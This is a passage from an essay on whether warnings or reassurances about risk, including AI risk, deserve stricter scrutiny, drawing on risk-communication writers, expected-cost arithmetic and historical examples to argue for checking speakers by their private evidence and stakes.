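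A study comparing warnings with reassurances would have to be large. If, for example, 40 per cent of warnings and 30 per cent of reassurances closed off options, the study would need about 350 messages from each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, and Pérez-Urbina compared 14.

### Should warnings face stricter scrutiny?

Some people think warnings need more checking than reassurance does. They argue that fear narrows attention, so frightened people check less; that warnings can push unstable people towards violence; and that audiences question warnings too little.

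David Ropeik, a former environmental reporter who became a risk consultant, argued for the last of these in Undark's *Cheese Powder and Other Hobgoblins* (2017). The New York Times had reported that macaroni cheese might contain "high concentrations" of phthalates, a group of industrial chemicals. The phrase came from the advocacy groups that had paid for the tests. The highest level in any sample was about 400 times lower than the legal limit for children's toys. Ropeik admits that the toy limit may be the wrong comparison, since some samples exceeded federal guidelines for bottled water. But he argues that the reporter never questioned the phrase, and would have if it had come from a chemical company. He also read 18 versions of a story about pollutants in tap water, none of which challenged the campaigners who had supplied the data.

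Academic work on AI catastrophe isn't always careful either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". But their examples include accelerationist models of economic growth, so people who warn about AI risk aren't the only ones who make such claims.

The argument about fear applies to more than warnings about AI. The China argument also uses fear, and misplaced calm can stop people from checking too. Peter Sandman, who advised companies, governments and campaigners on risk controversies for over 30 years, points out in *The Outrage Industries* that doctors, safety managers and parents spend much of their time alarming people. If we distrusted every message meant to arouse concern, we would also have to distrust a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking.

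Abrams's own evidence weakens the argument from violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is more than 100 million people, and hardly any of them attack anyone. A belief that so many people hold peacefully can't do much by itself to cause violence. Abrams could fairly reply that a message heard by millions needs to drive only one of them to violence. That is a good reason for speakers to condemn violence, but it doesn't make the warning less likely to be true.

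Ropeik's complaint may not apply well to AI. He was describing reporters who distrusted industry and trusted its critics. Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the industry, so a reporter with the same instincts would be more likely to call them hype. Jacobin and the New Republic have both published articles that call such warnings hype.

### Should reassurance face stricter scrutiny?

The opposite position is that people who calm the public usually have more money, control the information and profit from calm. Sandman says the public already behaves as if it believed this. People expect both campaigners and companies to exaggerate, but they mind much more when a company exaggerates how safe something is.

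He thinks this may be justified, and compares public debate to a smoke alarm, which manufacturers make oversensitive because a false alarm matters much less than a missed fire. Companies are also powerful, and people hold the powerful to a higher standard than the weak.

Sandman doesn't think campaigners are more honest than companies. He once spent an hour with a client, a mining company, searching a campaign group's website for the lies the company said were there. They found no lies, only one-sided and debatable claims, and then found the same kind of claims on the company's own site. He thinks both sides believe they are "misleading toward the truth". During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the utility announced that the reactor was "cooling according to design" while many things were going wrong. Its publicity director later told Sandman that reactors are designed to cool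 even after serious mistakes.

The premises of this position fit only some of the people who offer reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics with no secret test results, while Anthropic is a large company that issues alarming statements about models that only it can examine. Sandman notes that campaigners also benefit from alarm, through donations and membership. The gap in political money is also smaller than the David and Goliath comparison suggests, since Public First Action raised nearly two-thirds as much as Leading the Future.

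A more defensible rule would be to check speakers more closely the more evidence they hold that nobody else can see and the more they stand to gain from being believed. It would call for equally close checks of OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach and Anthropic's account of how dangerous its Mythos model was. Campaigners and professors who argue from published evidence would need less checking, whichever side they take.

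### The same honesty, different burdens of proof

Honesty and burden of proof are easy to confuse. A person can be strictly honest and still think we should act before we are sure.

Suppose people lose 1 by taking a precaution, whether or not the danger is real, and the precaution always works. If they don't take it and a catastrophe happens, they lose 100. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, people who do nothing lose 100 × *p* on average. The precaution is worth taking when that is more than 1, so *p* must be above 1 per cent. At 3 per cent, people who do nothing lose 3 on average and people who take the precaution lose 1. It would be right to take the precaution even though the catastrophe will probably never happen.

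So a warner only has to show that the probability of disaster is above 1 per cent, while someone who says the precaution is unnecessary has to show that the probability is below 1 per cent, which is often much harder. Suppose a company promises that a safeguard fails less than once in 100 uses, and has tested it 100 times without a failure. A safeguard that fails three times in 100 would pass all 100 tests about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100 with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 tests without a failure.

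None of this allows a speaker to exaggerate. The table shows what happens when someone misstates the probability tenfold and people believe him.

| Speaker's honest estimate | What he says | What people do | Average cost | Cost if he had been honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | Take the precaution | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3% | 0.3% | Nothing | 3 | 1 |

Both speakers made people worse off, but the reassuring one did more harm because underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it. That difference is the only remaining reason to check reassuring messages more strictly.

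A warner who believes the risk is 3 per cent but says 30 can do harm even if people should take the precaution either way, because they will also use his number for other decisions. Suppose a stricter measure, such as a long halt, costs 20 and is worth taking only if the risk is above 20 per cent. People who believe the warner would spend 20 to avoid an average loss of 3, when the cheaper precaution would have been enough.

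Exaggeration may also reduce speakers' credibility, though perhaps less than they fear. Sandman says most people who evacuate for a hurricane that misses them evacuate the next time too. In his view, overstating how sure you are seems to damage trust more than overstating how bad the disaster would be.

Accelerationists can accept the arithmetic and dispute the estimates of harm. If slowing AI delayed cures or gave China a lasting lead, a needless precaution might do 50 units of harm, and it would be justified only if the chance of catastrophe were above 50 per cent. The arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction. If missing the catastrophe did a million units of harm, a one-in-a-million chance would justify the precaution, and anyone who could imagine a big enough disaster could demand almost anything. Warners therefore need real evidence for their probability, even if it is small.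 Supporters of a precaution should say what harm it would do, just as opponents should say what would happen if they are wrong.

Honest messages on the two sides would look fairly similar. In May 2026, during a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, Sandman advised experts to attach a "verbal asterisk" to every reassuring message (*Hantavirus Uncertainty in the Wake of COVID*, 2026). They should say that they didn't expect a new pandemic, could be wrong, and were taking more precautions than they thought they needed. A developer could do the same when it gives assurances about its safeguards. Someone warning about AI could say that many experts think the danger is much smaller, and that he wants a safety law because even a small chance of harm would justify it.

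### The charge of manipulation as a tactic

Calling a message manipulative can be a way of avoiding its argument. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, warned that the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse would kill people. An engineer named Harold Brown, with help from Edison's laboratory, electrocuted dogs in public to make the point. Edison's commercial motive would have been easy to expose, but exposing it would not have shown whether the danger was real. High-voltage overhead wires were in fact killing people in New York. Edison was wrong about the remedy, since insulation and underground cables made alternating current safe enough to become the standard.

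The charge of manipulation is also easy to believe. *Public policy for thee, but not for me* (Cornwell and Krantz, 2014) summarises earlier research which found that people consistently think others are easier to manipulate than they are themselves. Someone who hears that the public is being manipulated will probably agree, and will probably think she is an exception. The accuser also doesn't have to show that the message changed anyone's mind.

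Some accusations of manipulation would apply whatever the accused did, such as those that treat a company's warnings as marketing and its silence as a cover-up. Accusations like these are not evidence of manipulation.

A speaker's motive matters much more when he asks to be taken at his word, as the paid influencers did, than when he gives reasons that others can check. Andreessen profits from AI, which is a good reason to look closely at his comparison of coal and nuclear power, but his motive doesn't change the death rates for either.

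The rule applies equally to charges against people who play down the risk. Evidence that a lobbyist uses the China argument because it works in Washington does not show that China is harmless, nor does evidence that someone paid for articles against "doomers" show that the doomers are right. An accusation is useful when the accuser identifies the message, explains what it hid or distorted, and gives evidence that the accused could dispute. Model Republic did this when it published its findings about the tracked links, whereas someone who just calls an opponent a "grifter" does not.
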